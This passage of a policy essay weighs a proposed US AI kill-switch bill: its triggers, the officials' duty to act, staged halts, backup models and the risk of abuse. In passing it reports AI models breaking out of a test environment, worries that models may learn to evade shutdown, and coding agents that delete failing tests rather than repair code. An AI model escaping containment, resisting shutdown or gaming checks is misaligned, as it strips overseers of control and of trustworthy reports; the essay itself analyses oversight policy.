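The bill covers systems whose training used more than $100 million of computing, if the company offers them to others and earned at least $500 million from them in the previous calendar year. Read literally, the revenue condition excludes a model in its first months on sale, such as Fable 5 in June, because it had no sales the year before. The department could fix this by changing the definitions by rule, and could also update them as training costs fall.

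The events must also happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". The July break-in began in a test, so the bill might not have covered the incident that prompted it. Officials could argue that the break-in itself wasn't red-teaming (deliberately probing a system for faults), because the bill defines that as testing in a controlled environment and the models had left theirs. But the bill doesn't define "other structured testing", and one of the models was not on sale.

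The bill's more basic weakness is that it doesn't require reluctant officials to act. It requires companies to keep a switch but says only that the secretary "may" issue an order. Congress could borrow from the banking rules and require a short suspension within, say, 72 hours of a confirmed incident, unless two named officials publish their reasons for waiting.

*Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) reports that the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee in late November. Lieu, whom House Democrats had just elected to their fourth-highest post, wanted it passed before the current Congress ends in early January. If it isn't, its supporters will have to reintroduce it in the next House, which Democrats will control. In September Senator John Kennedy, a Republican, planned a separate bill to require shutdown mechanisms, but senators in both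 parties expected no progress. Senator Mark Warner said, "We never do anything until we have a holy heck moment" (Stanciuc, *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, 2026).

### Would a kill switch work safely?

DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) raises the concern that future models may learn to get around a shutdown mechanism. Yona, in *Bipartisan Bill Seeks ‘Kill Switch’ for Frontier AI Models After Cyber Incident*, doubts that anyone could shut down a system that had already escaped. A developer's switch can't stop copies running on other people's machines, including open-weight models they have downloaded. But the largest commercial models still run mostly in data centres that their developers own or rent, so a switch is useful if someone presses it early.

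Security experts worry that unauthorized people might use the kill switch. CyberScoop's opinion article *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip’s mistakes* compares the bill to an encryption chip that the NSA developed in 1993 with built-in government access. A year later, researchers found a flaw that let others exploit that access. The comparison is imperfect, as the article partly acknowledges. The bill gives officials no remote access, and companies can already switch off models that they host, as Anthropic did in June. Still, an attacker who gained control of the switch could cut off every business that relied on the model.

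The article also argues that foreign governments won't want AI agents that Washington can order offline. That is a real commercial cost, but those governments had already seen the risk in the June order, which was issued without any new law. A clear list of conditions might worry them less than the present uncertainty does.

### Who makes the decision

Making an agency independent can reduce the political pressure on its officials. An official whom the president can dismiss has to think about the president's promises on growth and China, while one with a fixed term has less to fear. The best evidence is that American governors' election campaigns delayed bank closures only where governors controlled the officials responsible for them. The Kill Switch Act would give the power to act to a member of the cabinet, whom the president can dismiss.

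Legal independence can be weak in practice. The director of Britain's Serious Fraud Office was independent, but when he dropped the BAE inquiry he had to rely on the government's account of the danger of continuing it. To judge such dangers itself, an AI agency would need its own testers and access to secret intelligence. Even then, the government might dismiss its members, as President Trump dismissed members of several independent commissions in 2025. As a compromise, a technical body could decide whether a trigger for action had been met, and an elected official would have to grant any exception in public.

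### Short halts and backup models

Officials are less likely to delay a step that they can easily undo. American stock exchanges apply this principle by stopping trading for 15 minutes when the S&P 500 falls 7% in a day. They did so four times in March 2020, and no one had to decide whether the panic was bad enough. China introduced a similar rule in January 2016, but it made investors rush to sell before trading stopped, and regulators dropped it within a week. A government can abandon a pre-commitment that turns out badly, so legislators should expect pressure to repeal one after its first expensive use.

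The Kill Switch Act suggests slowing a model down, then disabling one of its abilities, then suspending it, and finally shutting it down. It also mentions moving customers to a backup system or an earlier version. If the problem were a model's ability to attack computer systems, officials could have that ability disabled while hospitals kept using the model to summarise records. Mild steps can become an excuse for avoiding stronger ones, so each should have a deadline, after which officials take the next step unless the developer has fixed the fault.

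Backup models reduce the damage a shutdown would cause, which gives officials less reason to hesitate. TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) warns that a shutdown order could interrupt businesses that have no second model ready. Developers could write contingency plans that list the customers who can't manage without a model and say which older or competing model would take over. Regulators could then test a plan by switching some of those customers to the backup for an hour. These drills would show whether competitors had enough spare chips, and would give officials better evidence of the harm a halt would cause than a company's warning of disaster.

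### Building the state's capacity early

Winter and Bullock of LawAI think governments should prepare to regulate without yet imposing heavy rules, an approach they call "radical optionality". They assume that AI could transform society as much as the industrial revolution did, perhaps within ten years, but that nobody knows what form the dangers will take. Competent agencies take years to build, so governments should start building them before knowing which rules they need.

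Winter and Bullock propose confidential reports from developers, legal protection for whistle-blowers, better-funded government testing and a "reserve corps" of private experts the government could call on in an emergency. They also favour rules that take effect only when a stated condition is met. Most of this would require little of developers. Under a reporting rule that the Biden administration proposed, about five companies would each have had to send the government one email every few months. Winter and Bullock would let governments spend almost without limit on such preparation, because even a small chance of handling the change better would justify the money.

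This approach addresses ignorance, which can cause both delay and overreaction. Officials who had already tested Fable 5 could have judged Amazon's warning much better in June. But being able to judge a risk doesn't make officials willing to act on it. Bank supervisors had examiners, data and watch lists, and still often waited. Governments that follow Winter and Bullock's advice would also need some rule that makes officials act on what they know.

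The essay may also underestimate how fast politics can change. It argued in April 2026 that a moratorium on data-centre construction had no realistic chance of becoming law soon, but New York's legislature voted for one less than seven weeks later.

### A rival's promise to halt

If a rival halts too, a government does not give up its lead by stopping, so a much lower level of danger justifies a halt. A joint halt works only if each side can check that the other has stopped. Inspectors would need to know how developers divide their computing between training new models and running existing ones. In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, proposed verified disclosures of this kind as a basis for governing AI.

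Britain wants to use its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies that includes the United States and China, to agree a "Manchester Compact". The Prime Minister's Office announced on 30 November that the compact would cover human control of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Disclosure and checks could help build trust between rivals, but the announcement included no promise to halt development and no way to verify such a promise.

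### When acting becomes too easy

A vindictive government could punish a company with the same powers a cautious one would use to stop a dangerous model. The June order shows why developers fear this. Officials cited national security but published no evidence, and the order followed a political quarrel. Winter and Bullock left broader emergency powers out of their proposals because a government could use such powers to entrench itself or punish its political enemies. They cite the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic as an example. They think the government appeared to be abusing powers meant for foreign adversaries, although a government might need to take the same actions in a real emergency.

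The Kill Switch Act has some protections. Orders must be proportionate, the department must report each one to Congress, and companies can go to court. But the act defines a loss-of-control scenario so broadly that it could arguably cover a coding agent that deletes a failing test instead of repairing the program. Most developers' agents probably do this sometimes, so an official could choose which company to punish. Officials might not even need to issue an order, since a company that fears one may give them what they want first.

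A narrow duty to act is safer than a broad power, because it limits both reluctance and favouritism. If every developer with a confirmed break-in must be suspended for two weeks, officials can't spare a friendly company or single out a hostile one without breaking the rule. Orders against AI developers could also work like temporary restraining orders, which an American judge can issue without hearing the other side but which expire within 14 days unless the court extends them. Officials who wanted more time would have to show a judge their evidence. A company would then lose at most a couple of weeks' sales to an unjustified order, although repeated orders could still do serious harm.

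### How much time slow procedures have

On 10 November 2026 the AI Futures Project moved its forecasts sharply earlier. Everyone who wrote the update now thinks that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. In August the group had said that its forecasts had changed little, so the new dates could easily move again. Even so, a procedure for government action should still work if those dates prove right.

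Most lawmaking is slow by this standard. The EU agreed on binding rules for general-purpose models in December 2023 but could not enforce them until August 2026. If the Kill Switch Act became law at the end of December 2026, the government could issue emergency orders at once, but the rules requiring companies to maintain a working switch would not be due until about the end of March 2027. If Congress took another year to pass the bill, that deadline would move to spring 2028. The bill's 15-day reporting deadline also looks long when an AI agent can break into a company within days. Moran's separate AI Incident Reporting Act would allow only seven days, as Rep. Ted Lieu's office explains in *AI models are escaping their cages. It’s time for a kill switch* (2026).

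Short timelines also weaken part of the case for radical optionality, since an agency that takes years to build may not be ready in time for the decisions it was meant to inform. But within a few months, government agencies could approve backup models for their own essential work, rehearse a switch to them, and agree with developers how serious a fault must be before a model goes offline.
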